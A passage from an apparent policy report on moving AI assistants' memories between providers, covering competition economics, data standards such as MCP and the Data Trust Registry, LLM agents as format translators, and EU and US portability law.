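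The British result has held up reasonably well. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the data with a different type of curve and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%. That figure depends on assuming the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman remained concerned about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

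This curve can't give a reliable number for AI, because a developer that loses money while it builds data centres would score above 1, implying more than perfect competition, when it may just be investing. The mechanism behind the curve is easier to apply. The leading assistants are close in quality, so making it easier to switch between them should push their developers to improve. A start-up several years behind might give up sooner, unless portability also makes it easier to catch up by letting the start-up begin with the data its new users bring.

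### Internet Explorer, 2001 to 2006

Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001. More than nine in ten web users were soon using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft could have sent nearly all of them a better browser. It didn't release version 7 until October 2006.

Microsoft added a pop-up blocker and security fixes to Internet Explorer in 2004, but people who wanted tabs had to use another browser. Firefox reached version 1.0 that November, and many switched to it before Internet Explorer 7 appeared. Web designers also couldn't rely on newer standards while most of their visitors used a browser that handled them badly, so a centralised product was holding back an open system.

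This fits the replacement effect, since a better free browser would have earned Microsoft little while it had no serious rival. Microsoft was also struggling with security problems and a much-delayed version of Windows, so this isn't a clean test. But it shows that a company able to update everyone at once, as WhatsApp did so well, won't necessarily do so. Firefox could compete partly because it opened the same websites and could import people's bookmarks.

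### Would companies still invest in memory?

The remaining argument comes from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, which warns that portability rules may lead companies to invest less in their platforms because competitors would share the benefits. By the same reasoning, OpenAI wouldn't pay to build a detailed memory of the translator if Anthropic could get it for free.

OpenAI invests, but so does the translator whenever she corrects a draft, and she has more reason to make corrections if she can keep the result. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, makes this argument for independent developers who build AI agents on a large company's platform. After a developer has done the work, the platform can raise its fees or send customers to its own agent instead. Developers who expect this will build less. The right to take their work elsewhere protects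 them while still letting the platform change its prices when its costs change.

A simplified version of Xie's model shows why the platform might grant that right voluntarily. Suppose each unit of a developer's effort creates $10 of value, and *e* units cost the developer *e*²/2 dollars. After the work is done, the platform pays only what the work would earn elsewhere, *r* dollars per unit. The developer therefore puts in *r* units of effort, and the platform keeps *(10 − r) × r* dollars.

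| What a unit of work earns elsewhere | Effort | Platform's profit | Combined gain, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 units | $16 | $18.00 |
| $5 | 5 units | $25 | $37.50 |
| $8 | 8 units | $16 | $48.00 |

The platform earns more by making the work fairly portable than by locking it in, but it still makes the work much less portable than would be best for both sides together. Xie finds that a platform can also be too open, if moving work causes enough duplication, fragmentation or security problems. The model concerns businesses, and most users probably don't plan their corrections this carefully, though someone who spends a weekend setting up ten client projects might.

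Chen and colleagues model a memory that the user and the company maintain together, and they also compare ways of dividing the rights to it. The user stops correcting the memory if the company has all the rights, and the company stops maintaining it if the user has them all. When the two contribute about equally, an arrangement that rewards both does better than either extreme. Ordinary portability is closer to this middle ground than the word "ownership" suggests, because OpenAI keeps earning the translator's subscription as long as its assistant is worth staying with.

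Their warning that wider use can reduce the supply of new memory also has a precise condition. When users receive no payment, it happens if:

*k_S × λ > k_P × (1 − 2n)*

Here *k_S* and *k_P* are how productive the user's and the company's efforts are, *λ* is the harm to the user from each use, and *n* is the share of potential buyers who get access. Once more than half of the buyers have access, any harm is enough to meet the condition. But the buyers are businesses that license someone else's memory, so the condition hardly applies to a translator moving her own memory.

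### What happened after banks opened their data

Some of this has been tested in banking. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, studied the open banking policies of 49 countries, which let customers share their transaction records with other financial companies. After a country adopted such a policy, the number of venture capital deals in financial start-ups rose by a third and the amount invested doubled. There was no sign of a rise beforehand, which makes it less likely that governments were reacting to a boom. In Britain, small businesses that were eligible to share their data became more likely to borrow from a new non-bank lender.

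This evidence covers investment by entrants, but the objection is about incumbents. In an earlier draft of the same study, Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2022) modeled incumbents as well. In their model, a bank with exclusive access to its customers' data expects to profit from it later, which gives the bank an extra reason to win those customers. Sharing the data weakens that incentive, and they found the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Banks are also an imperfect comparison for AI assistants, because a bank produces transaction records just by processing payments, whereas a good memory takes deliberate engineering.

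More investment isn't always good for users. In the model in *Data Portability on the Internet*, a right to portability raises new services' profits and the total gains from the market, but those services also collect more data, which can leave users worse off. In *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy*, Cong and Mayer (2023) point out that individual users have no reason to consider how sharing their data affects companies' investment or competition. Cong and Mayer find that data sharing doesn't solve this problem, but a union that coordinated users' decisions could.

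For assistants, portability seems more likely to redirect investment than to end it. A rival can import a saved note that a client dislikes exclamation marks, but not ChatGPT's ability to retrieve that note when it is relevant and leave it out otherwise. If users can take their notes with them, a company gains less from collecting them and more from using them well.

The events of 2026 are some evidence against the prediction that portable memory would end investment in memory. By March, Anthropic's import tool could extract ChatGPT's memories without OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI still rebuilt its memory system in June. This proves little, because it was one company's decision, the work may have begun before March, and the exports were far from complete.

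### Central models and memory that users hold

Marlinspike's 2016 post also makes an argument that applies fairly well to user-held memory. People keep their friends' phone numbers in their own phones, and a new messaging app can use those numbers to find their friends. Marlinspike thought this had made it much easier to move between centralised services. Leading apps came and went, and even the most successful had to keep improving. Users held a small record whose format rarely changed, while each company could still change its app as fast as it liked.

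Matrix objected that anyone who changes messaging apps must persuade friends to follow and ends up with conversations scattered across several services. The translator doesn't have to persuade anyone to use Claude, but her conversations are scattered, and a memory she held herself would address that.

Programmers already have something close to this arrangement. Claude Code keeps its project notes in files on the user's computer, where Codex can read them, and Anthropic can replace the model without anyone else's agreement. A new model can reach every user in a day even if the format of the notes hasn't changed for years. Companies can also keep learning from the conversations that pass through their models, so storing the memory elsewhere doesn't have to split that data any further.

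However, Marlinspike wrote in 2022 that "people do not want to run their own servers," and most probably won't want to maintain a memory store either, so some company would host it for them. Marlinspike still held the original of his missing NFT, but that didn't help him because every app looked it up through OpenSea. Similarly, if every assistant read the translator's memory through one host, the host could hide an entry from all of them.

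He suggested accepting that companies will run the servers and using cryptography so that people don't have to trust those companies. The host could store an encrypted copy of her memory, with the key on her phone, and she could keep a second copy elsewhere. This would protect her from the host but not from the assistant, which has to read a note to use it.

Writing to the memory is harder than reading it, because assistants would write most of the record instead of the user, and two of them might draw opposite conclusions from the same week. If ChatGPT notes that a client now prefers formal letters and Claude notes the reverse, someone has to decide which entry to keep, and each assistant needs the author and date of the other's note.

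## Standards for moving and sharing memory

ChatGPT and Claude can exchange the author and date of each note only if their developers agree on how to record them. A common file format would specify this. Sharing memory may also require agreement on how to send the file, how several assistants can use one copy, and how to check who receives it. Companies can agree on any of these without the others.

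Suppose the translator tells ChatGPT in March that she is vegetarian, then starts eating fish in June. Each kind of agreement would affect the note differently:

| What companies agree on | In March | In June |
|---|---|---|
| A file format | Claude can find the note in an exported file, with its date and source | The file still has the March note until she exports again |
| A transfer method | ChatGPT sends the note straight to Claude once she approves | Claude keeps the old note unless the method also sends corrections |
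| Live access to a shared store | Both assistants read the note from one place | Both can read the correction, but either may have kept its own copy of the old note |
| Vetting of recipients | OpenAI can check that the service asking for the note is genuine and handles data properly | The note stays as it was, but OpenAI can stop sending data to a service that has lost its approval |

### Formats for chats and for memories

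The Data Transfer Initiative's conversation schema is a format for whole chat histories. It specifies which fields a file contains and how they fit together, covering messages, context and metadata. It began in August 2024 with Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, which was turning towards business customers and wanted to let its existing users take their chats elsewhere. The initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* reported that one provider offered a structured export at the time and none offered a structured import. The plan was to get several companies to agree on a shared format.

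The Initiative now publishes the schema openly and lists it as active work. But it names only one assistant developer, Inflection, as a partner in building the schema, and the large assistants still export chats in their own formats.

A file in this format would contain the translator's remark about being vegetarian and, much later, her remark about fish. The new assistant would have to work out which one still applied. A format for memories would store the conclusion instead. Portable AI Memory's *Specification v1.0* describes such a format. Its one required file holds the memories, the relations between them, an index of conversations and data for checking the file's integrity. A relation could link the June note to the March note it replaces. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers used to search text by meaning, go in a separate optional file. This is sensible because another assistant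 may not be able to use them.

OpenAI doesn't support the Portable AI Memory format, so someone still has to convert its exports. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* explains how, but warns that OpenAI may change the layout of its exports without notice.

One rival proposal, Sygil PBC's *Sygil Protocol* (2026), defines its own schema for personal data and a simple language for querying it. Sygil submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's standards. The IETF's formats for email, calendars and contacts have lasted for decades, but it has produced few formats for personal data since. The Data Transfer Initiative attributes this partly to members who argue at length over details such as a field's name, even when the choice hardly matters.

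### Principles and direct transfers

The Initiative's five principles for AI, which Riley first set out in August 2025, cover much more than formats:

1. Users should be able to download their data or have it sent directly to another service, in a structured and documented format.
2. This should include personal data used to customise the service, but not training data or model weights.
3. Transfer tools should follow an open specification and work on a reciprocal basis.
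4. AI services should communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. Both companies in a direct transfer should vet each other's security.

These principles are goals, so engineers couldn't test a product against them as they could against a file format. The Initiative also doesn't require a particular protocol. Reciprocity is perhaps the most demanding principle, because a developer that imports chats from its rivals would have to let its own users leave just as easily.

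For direct transfers, the Data Transfer Initiative runs the Data Transfer Project, open-source software that companies began building together in 2018. It connects over a dozen services through adapters, each of which converts between one service's format and a common one. Connecting ten services directly would take 90 translators, one for each direction between every pair, while the common format requires only 20 adapters, one for export and one for import at each service. But in March 2026, the Initiative said that direct transfers of AI data were still a work in progress, with few exceptions.

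LOLA, a draft specification for moving accounts between independent social media servers such as Mastodon's, copies the account first. The user can then check the copy before redirecting followers and closing the old account. An assistant's memory could be moved in the same order, so that users could check what the import had missed before deleting the original.

### Vetting the company that receives the data

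A company that sends someone's data to another service has to make sure the service is genuine and reasonably secure. Each platform currently runs its own review. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Announcing DTI's Data Trust Registry* (2025) describes a hypothetical start-up for sharing wedding photos that could spend two years applying to the services where people keep their pictures. One service might approve it and another refuse because their questions differ slightly.

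The registry is meant to replace most of this with one review. For Trust Level 1, which covers less sensitive data, reviewers check a company's identity, privacy policy and secure communications. Level 2 adds an outside security audit and stronger authentication. The translator's memory covers her health and finances, and even a note about diet can hint at religion, so an assistant requesting all of it should probably need Level 2.

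*DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (Data Transfer Initiative, 2026) reports that the registry's pilot ended in April 2026 with far more than the ten companies it had aimed for. Meta uses the registry's approvals when deciding which companies can connect to its portability tools, and Google is helping to shape the registry. Approved companies have been able to display a badge since June. Helmit, a German start-up with Level 2 approval, displays one. Its software scans children's social media messages on the family's device and alerts parents only to threats such as grooming.

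The adopters are mostly small companies that want data from large platforms. The Data Transfer Initiative is still working out what vetting should involve when one AI service sends data to another.

The Initiative's trust model includes rules for expiry, revocation and appeal, and the Initiative expects fewer refusals than approvals. However, vetting covers only direct transfers. If OpenAI refused to send the translator's memory to a dubious new assistant, she could still download the file and upload it herself without OpenAI knowing. People still mostly move their memories between the main assistants by hand, so the registry can't yet protect them from a bad choice.

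### How the Model Context Protocol carries a memory

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives assistants live access to outside data. The assistant's harness acts as a client, and an outside service runs a server that offers tools the model can use. If the translator kept her memory in an independent store, it might work like this:

1. She connects ChatGPT and Claude to the store's server and approves their access.
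2. Each harness asks the server which tools it has. The server returns two, with descriptions in ordinary English: one searches her memory and the other saves a new note.
3. In March she tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian. The model requests the saving tool, and the harness passes the request to the server, which stores the note.
4. In April she asks Claude for a restaurant in Porto. The model requests a search for food preferences, and the harness adds the result to the context.
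5. In June she tells Claude that she now eats fish. Claude saves that too, and the store contains two notes that disagree.

MCP specifies how to list a server's tools, call them and return results. The server's developer decides what a "memory" is. One store might hold each memory as a sentence, while another has a field for diet with a start date. Both work because the model can read the tool descriptions and adapt.

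The same freedom causes the problem in June. The store determines whether a new note replaces an old one and whether deleting a note removes every copy. A developer could add a tool for corrections, but Claude would still have to detect the conflict and use the tool. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) does not include memory among its five priority areas.

An agent could also use MCP to copy data from one service to another by connecting to both. The Data Transfer Initiative is interested in this but points out that it may give another company access to the data, and that hostile text could mislead the agent. Both services must also offer suitable tools. For example, Claude can't use MCP to read ChatGPT's memory unless OpenAI makes that memory available through a server.

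### How quickly MCP has changed

MCP is a good test of the claim that shared protocols freeze, because thousands of independent developers use it. It has had five versions in less than two years:

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release |
| March 2025 | Servers that run remotely, with authorisation |
| June 2025 | Servers can ask the user for information; structured results |
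| November 2025 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| July 2026 | Each request stands alone, with no opening handshake |

The July change makes a popular server easier to run, because any of its machines can answer any request. The change is called "stateless", but the word refers only to the connection, so a memory store would still keep the translator's notes.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and controlled it at first. The project adopted formal rules for proposing changes in July 2025, and in December Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects. The MCP team said at the time that the same maintainers would keep making the technical decisions.

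These maintainers can still act quickly. They updated the official software libraries for four programming languages on the day of the July release. From 2027 they plan two releases a year, starting on 30 March, and proposals that aren't ready will wait for the next release (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). Monthly downloads of the libraries rose from over 90 million to over 700 million in the year to November 2026 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Automated systems can download the same library many times, so downloads don't measure the number of developers. Even so, growth of that size is hard to reconcile with stagnation.

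Servers have been much slower to adopt the new version. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, chose 1,000 servers at random from the official registry and contacted each in October and November. Among those that revealed which versions they supported, 79.7% showed support for only old versions in October and 72.9% in November.

Part of that fall came from old servers that had stopped responding. Of the 422 servers that supported only the old kind in October and could still be classified in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one. Sixteen of those 27 belonged to a single domain, and without it the share was 2.7%. Half of the old servers would upgrade in about ten and a half months at 6.4% a month, or in just over two years at 2.7%, and four more versions should have come out by the end of those two years.

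These figures count every server equally, so a hobby project counts as much as a server with a million users. The most heavily used servers may have upgraded sooner. About three in ten servers couldn't be classified because they required a login.

An assistant that supports both versions can keep using the old servers, and none of the 27 dropped the old version when they added the new one. The Model Context Protocol team also promised in July to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months. Wang and colleagues cite the much slower move to Python 3, a version of the programming language that broke older code. About eight years after its release, 49 of 51 applications in one study still worked with Python 2.

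An open standard's specification can develop quickly while most of its users lag behind. MCP has had unusual advantages, including a small group of decision-makers and support from all the main assistant developers. Those developers wanted their products to reach more outside data, but they may be less eager to agree on a standard that helps their customers leave.

Fast change has also brought new risks. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security study of MCP, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised to assistants, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host but kept the same name. If a memory store changed in the same way, a tool the translator had approved for saving preferences could begin to collect more data. The study recommends that the registry keep versions of tool descriptions so that an assistant can show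 what has changed.

### A memory store outside any assistant

The proposed Human Context Protocol would add the rules about people that MCP lacks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a layer of personal memory that its owner governs and shares selectively "by role, consent, and purpose". For instance, a restaurant-booking agent could learn that the translator is vegetarian without seeing her clients' rates. The Lab based the plan on material for a workshop run jointly by the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The plan's main applications are in education and health.

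The plan also aims to record people's lasting goals, which their recent clicks may not reveal. Someone who has ordered three takeaways this week may still want help cooking at home.

The protocol is still a research project. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is asking the public for ideas, and it plans to develop standards, ways of governing them and example software. Even a finished version could control only what leaves the store, not what the booking agent's developer does with the note afterwards.

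Some independent services for moving memory already exist. Koodos Labs treats a person's context as something to store apart from any assistant and load when needed. Fabric's open-source tool runs on the user's own computer instead, so an agent can draw on old ChatGPT conversations or Instagram stories without access to the original accounts.

A shared store needs funding, mainly for security, customer support and good search, which cost far more than keeping the text. If each person has 200 notes of about 100 characters, a million people's notes take up 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The Lab's summary calls for new infrastructure but doesn't identify who would fund it.

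The translator could pay for the store through a subscription. In the earlier example, assistant B was worth $1 a month more to her than A if her whole memory moved with her. A fee of $1 a month would cancel that gain, even if the store preserved everything. Advertising would avoid the fee but give the store's operator a reason to study her notes, and she may have left her old assistant to avoid that. Assistant developers could pay instead, but an operator that got most of its income from OpenAI might hesitate to make leaving ChatGPT easy. Public or charitable funding would avoid these conflicts while it lasted.

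The operator of the memory store could also become a new source of lock-in, to a degree that depends on what it does besides storing text. If the store only keeps notes, a user can export them and connect her assistants to another store in an afternoon. If it also selects which notes are relevant to each question, she may come to depend on how well it does that, and a rival with the same notes could serve her worse. After two years she might also have told 30 services what they may read, and she would have to set those permissions again unless the new store could import them.

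With a local store like Fabric's, she would never have to move her memory away from an operator, but she would have to back it up and keep it available on her phone and laptop. People who chose a hosted store would be much safer if they could first test leaving it, by exporting everything to a second store and checking whether their assistants still worked.

### Language models as translators

All these proposals may be less necessary because a language model can read almost any export. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* raised this possibility in 2025. If the importing service can interpret any format, it doesn't need adapters or a shared schema. The Initiative has since argued that lack of trust between companies is a bigger barrier than incompatible formats, and that having an AI write a translator between two similar formats is easier than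 getting everyone to adopt the same one. The import tools in Claude and Gemini already work with plain text in no particular layout.

Companies have had two reasons to keep their services closed: connections between services are expensive to build, and customers who can't take their data with them are less likely to leave. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that AI agents undermine both. An agent can write the code that converts one service's data into another's format. If a company provides no connection, the agent can use its website as a person would, by clicking buttons and copying text. Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability" and expect it whether or not companies cooperate.

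Their main evidence is the rapid progress of web agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the best success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. The large AI companies have also released agents that can use a browser. This supports the claim that agents can operate a closed website, though some companies already try to block them with tools such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected bots through pages of nonsense.

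Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents make mistakes. An agent may match two fields that don't correspond or leave out something important without anyone noticing. If an agent has a 99% chance of translating each note correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of translating 200 notes without a mistake. With a fixed format, ordinary software can at least check that the number of notes hasn't changed and that each has a date.

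Marro and Torr also warn that lock-in could move to the agents. A company whose agent handles millions of people's transfers would have considerable power over the services it connects, and might favour those that paid it. They recommend open-source agents and common protocols as protection, so even they don't expect translation to replace standards altogether.

### What a translator can't supply

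A model can convert a note such as "I am vegetarian" into any format, but only if it can access the note. An agent using the translator's account can copy what the website shows her, but not inferences that OpenAI keeps without displaying or reasoning that OpenAI has encrypted.

If a user gives an agent her password, it can read and delete everything in her account. OAuth, the common standard for limited access, could let the agent read her notes without having her password or being able to change anything. But OAuth usually requires the two companies to register with each other first, which becomes impractical when every service may need to connect to every other. Engineers at the IETF are working on ways to automate registration, largely because of AI agents. They are also trying to express finer limits, such as a maximum of $1,500 for a travel-booking agent. The service that holds the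 data has to enforce these limits, so a better language model couldn't create them by itself.

A translator also can't recover a note's provenance, the record of where it came from, once that record is lost. If ChatGPT only inferred that she was vegetarian from a menu she was translating, but the export reads "User is vegetarian", the next assistant can't tell that this was an inference.

The word "vegetarian" may also mislead. Some people who call themselves vegetarian eat fish, and others avoid even cheese made with animal rennet. A language model can read the user's original sentence and ask her about doubtful cases, whereas a rigid format with a field marked "diet: vegetarian" would hide the ambiguity. Neither can recover what she meant if nobody recorded it.

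A good standard could leave each note in plain words and standardize only a few facts about it: who wrote it, when, whether it was a statement or an inference, and which earlier note it replaces. Each note would also need a permanent identifier. If Claude rewrote "I am vegetarian" as "doesn't eat meat" without one, a later request to delete the original could miss the copy.

Even with an identifier, a standard can only carry her deletion request to every company that received the note. Whether those companies delete the note depends on their policies and what the law requires.

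## Legal rights to take data elsewhere

People in the European Union have a legal right to move some of their data from one AI assistant to another. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a person who has provided personal data to a company can get it back in a format that software can read and pass it to another company without obstruction. She can also have the first company send it directly to the second, where technically feasible.

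Lawmakers adopted the GDPR six years before ChatGPT existed, so applying Article 20 to an assistant's memory requires some interpretation. The main guide is *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), written by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators. The European Data Protection Board endorsed the guidelines when it replaced the Working Party in 2018.

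### When Article 20 applies

The right covers personal data about the user that she provided. It applies only when the company processes that data by automated means, and does so either with her consent or because a contract with her requires it. Using the right must not harm other people's rights.

The translator probably meets these conditions, since ChatGPT stores information about her as part of a service she signed up for. Someone who uses ChatGPT through an employer has a weaker claim. Employees often can't freely refuse consent, and employers process much of their staff's data on other legal grounds, so the Working Party leaves many of these cases to be decided individually.

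A company normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It can't charge a fee unless a request is clearly unfounded or excessive, and it can't refuse because of the cost of building an export system. The file must include enough information to be reusable. For example, the Working Party considers an email inbox saved as PDFs inadequate because the PDFs lose details that another email program needs. By the same standard, a chat export should probably show who wrote each message and when.

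The GDPR treats deletion as a separate right, so the translator would have to request it separately.

### Four kinds of data

What a user can take elsewhere depends on which data counts as "provided" by the user. The Working Party includes data that a company observes, such as a search history or the heartbeat recorded by a watch, but excludes what the company creates by analysing that data, such as a credit score. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World*, an academic work, also separates received and observed data from derived and inferred data, but warns of grey areas between them. Several of these grey areas arise in an assistant's memory.

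The GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, reaches further. It covers the personal data a company holds about someone, whoever created it:

| Data | Right to portability (Article 20) | Right of access (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't own a car", typed in a chat | Yes | Yes |
| A full transcript | Yes for her messages; less certain for the replies | Yes, as far as it concerns her |
| An inferred profile, such as "short of money" | Usually no | Yes |
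| A numerical index for searching her chats | Probably no | Arguable |

The sentence she typed is clearly portable. It is less clear whether the right also covers the note ChatGPT may have made from it, "User does not own a car," because she supplied the content but the company's software wrote the note. The Working Party wants "provided" read broadly, which favours including the note, but its guidelines don't cover paraphrases.

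It is also unclear whether the right to data portability covers an assistant's replies. An email provider has to hand over incoming messages as well as the ones a customer wrote, and an assistant's replies resemble incoming messages. But the assistant provider's own model generated them, and the Working Party excludes data created through personalisation. The main assistants include replies in their exports anyway, so users seldom need to establish a legal right to them.

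The company calculates the numerical index, made up of embeddings, from the text. Losing it matters little because another assistant can build its own from the transcript. Losing the inferences matters more, but if a portability export leaves them out, the company must still answer a request for them under the right of access. Users can also request the material that Jarin and colleagues found assistants had stored but didn't display. A company may withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people, though the Working Party says this can't justify refusing everything.

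The right of access doesn't require a company to provide data in a format designed for reuse or to transfer it to a competitor. That is a serious drawback with most software, but less so with an AI assistant, which can read ordinary prose. The translator could ask OpenAI for its inferences about her, delete the wrong ones and paste the rest into Claude. She might wait a month for a reply, so this wouldn't replace an import tool that takes a minute, but it could recover information the tool missed.

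The Working Party considers that a user who moves data under Article 20 has "provided" it to the new company. The same reasoning should apply when she copies one assistant's inference about her and pastes it into another. OpenAI could leave the inference "prefers morning deadlines" out of a portability export, but if she gave that note to Claude, she could later ask Anthropic to export it.

### Direct transfers and other people's data

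Article 20 gives people a much weaker right to have their data sent directly to another service. A transfer counts as technically feasible if the two systems can communicate securely and the recipient's system can take the data. The companies don't have to make their systems compatible, and the recipient doesn't have to accept the data. If Anthropic offered no way to receive a memory, OpenAI could explain that to the translator and give her a file instead.

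So two companies can each comply without ever making a direct transfer. The Data Transfer Initiative credits the GDPR with creating a general expectation that people can download their data, but says direct transfers have been much rarer. It doubts that technical feasibility is still a plausible barrier now that AI can do so much of the work.

The Working Party doesn't want companies to refuse an export simply because it includes data about other people. But the new provider may process that data only if it stays under the user's sole control and is used for purely personal or household needs. The provider can't use it for its own purposes, such as marketing.

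A remark about a colleague's divorce might meet this test, but the translator's client files are business records, so she and her new provider would need another legal basis for moving them. Training a model on imported chats that describe other people also seems hard to reconcile with the guidelines, unless the company first removes those people's details. The guidelines recommend tools that let users leave out other people's data.

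### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a stronger portability rule, but it covers only particular services of companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. Under a rule like this, Claude could receive the translator's June correction about eating fish soon after she gave it to ChatGPT, without her having to export her data again.

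OpenAI has no such duty. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Their 23 designated services include Google Search, Instagram and Windows, but no AI assistant, and the Commission has not designated one since. Alphabet and Microsoft therefore don't owe this duty for Gemini or Copilot as separate products, but the DMA already applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service.

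On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function must now meet requirements for risk assessments, independent audits and transparency. None of these requirements gives users a way to move their memories.

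The DMA's list of services includes "virtual assistants", meaning software that handles requests and uses them to open other services or control devices. A chatbot that only answers grammar questions fits this definition poorly, but one that reads email and books restaurants fits much better, so assistants may be moving into the category as they gain abilities. ChatGPT probably has enough users to qualify, since the DMA's usual threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million. But there is also a threshold for business users, and it is less clear who counts as a business user of an assistant.

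The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, wants the Commission to designate dominant assistants immediately. ICLE, a research centre generally sceptical of such regulation, notes that standalone AI products can't be designated unless they fit an existing category. The Commission decided in April 2026 not to rewrite the law, but says in its *DMA Review* that it will assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants. Newly designated companies get six months to comply, so a company designated in December 2026 would have until June 2027.

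OpenAI's obligations under the DMA would also depend on how the Commission categorized ChatGPT. If it designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI might have to share search data with competitors as well as give users access to their own data.

The DMA already helps assistants obtain other data. Users can transfer their Google searches, Amazon purchases and Instagram posts, and about 40 developers, including Fabric, have connected to the gatekeepers' transfer tools. Gatekeepers also need consent before combining someone's personal data across their services, and the Commission has been discussing with them how this applies to AI training. The consent requirement could limit Google's ability to use data from its older products to give Gemini an advantage. In July 2026, the Commission also ordered Google to open 11 Android features relevant to AI services to rival developers. A rival assistant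 should then be able to respond to a spoken command or book a restaurant in the background, as Gemini can.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to data from connected products, such as cars and smart speakers, and covers virtual assistants when they interact with those products. It also makes it easier to switch cloud providers and bans switching charges from January 2027, which may help companies that run their own AI systems in the cloud. The act does not create a general right to move a chatbot's memory.

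### Utah and other American states

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 20. The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) has been in force since 1 July 2026. It goes further than the GDPR in one respect, by requiring social media companies to provide live interfaces that let users share their data with other services through an open protocol.

The act doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary assistants because it applies to social media, which it defines as services that mainly display content from their account holders, let them create profiles and connect them with each other. Even for social networks, it excludes inferences the company has made. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but has to enforce the law within its existing budget.

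Utah's amended data-sharing act takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), a company must supply a requested copy of a user's data within five business days, let users choose which data to share, and get other people's consent before including their data. The amendments also state that no company has to receive data through the data-sharing interface. In March, one legislator proposed a substitute version that would have repealed the whole act, but the final bill kept it.

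Legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws, according to the Data Transfer Initiative. American states considered more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, and the Initiative can easily imagine states combining the two kinds of legislation. A state could extend a law like Utah's to AI assistants by changing a definition, but it would also need to reconsider the law's exclusion of inferences, because part of what an assistant remembers is inferred.

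General privacy laws already give some Americans a more limited right. Utah's law lets consumers obtain a copy of their data that they can take to another company. Californians can ask a business for the personal information it holds about them, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences the business made itself. Where inferences are concerned, Californians therefore have a clearer claim to a portable profile than Europeans do under Article 20.

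### Orders to share everyone's data

None of these rights would give Anthropic what OpenAI has learned from its other users. A regulator would have to order a company to share the data pooled from its users, and so far the main examples come from web search.

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a search gatekeeper to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with competing search engines. Google is the only search gatekeeper, according to the legal analysis *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). The Commission found Google's early efforts ineffective and then adopted a detailed decision on 16 July 2026. Google must begin sharing the data by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026).

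AI developers can qualify. The Commission's page on *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists AI chatbots with search functions among the eligible recipients. But Search Engine Journal reports that they can use the data only to improve search, not to train general AI models. This is very different from an individual's right to move her own data:

| | Article 20 | Google's search-data duty |
|---|---|---|
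| Who makes the request | The person the data is about | A competing search engine or chatbot |
| Data | One person's identifiable data | Many people's data, anonymised |
| Likely benefit | A better service for that person | Better search results for everyone |
| Price | Normally free | Based on Google's costs |

The hardest part of the decision is protecting privacy while keeping the data useful. In the Cliqz experiment, more data helped most with rare searches. But these searches are also more likely to identify someone, for example by combining an unusual illness with a small town. According to PPC Land, Google's own method removed almost every rare search. The Commission's method keeps far more detail, but it still removes some rare or long queries and relies on contracts and audits for further protection.

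Google says the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. The European Commission says it developed the method with privacy experts, and it lets Google check whether a recipient poses a serious security risk. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wrote in a letter on the draft measures that the anonymisation protects the person who typed a search, but the search may name somebody else. Google and the recipients must still follow the GDPR when handling that person's data. She also warned that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other settings. Conversations with an assistant would probably be harder to anonymise, since they are longer and more personal than searches.

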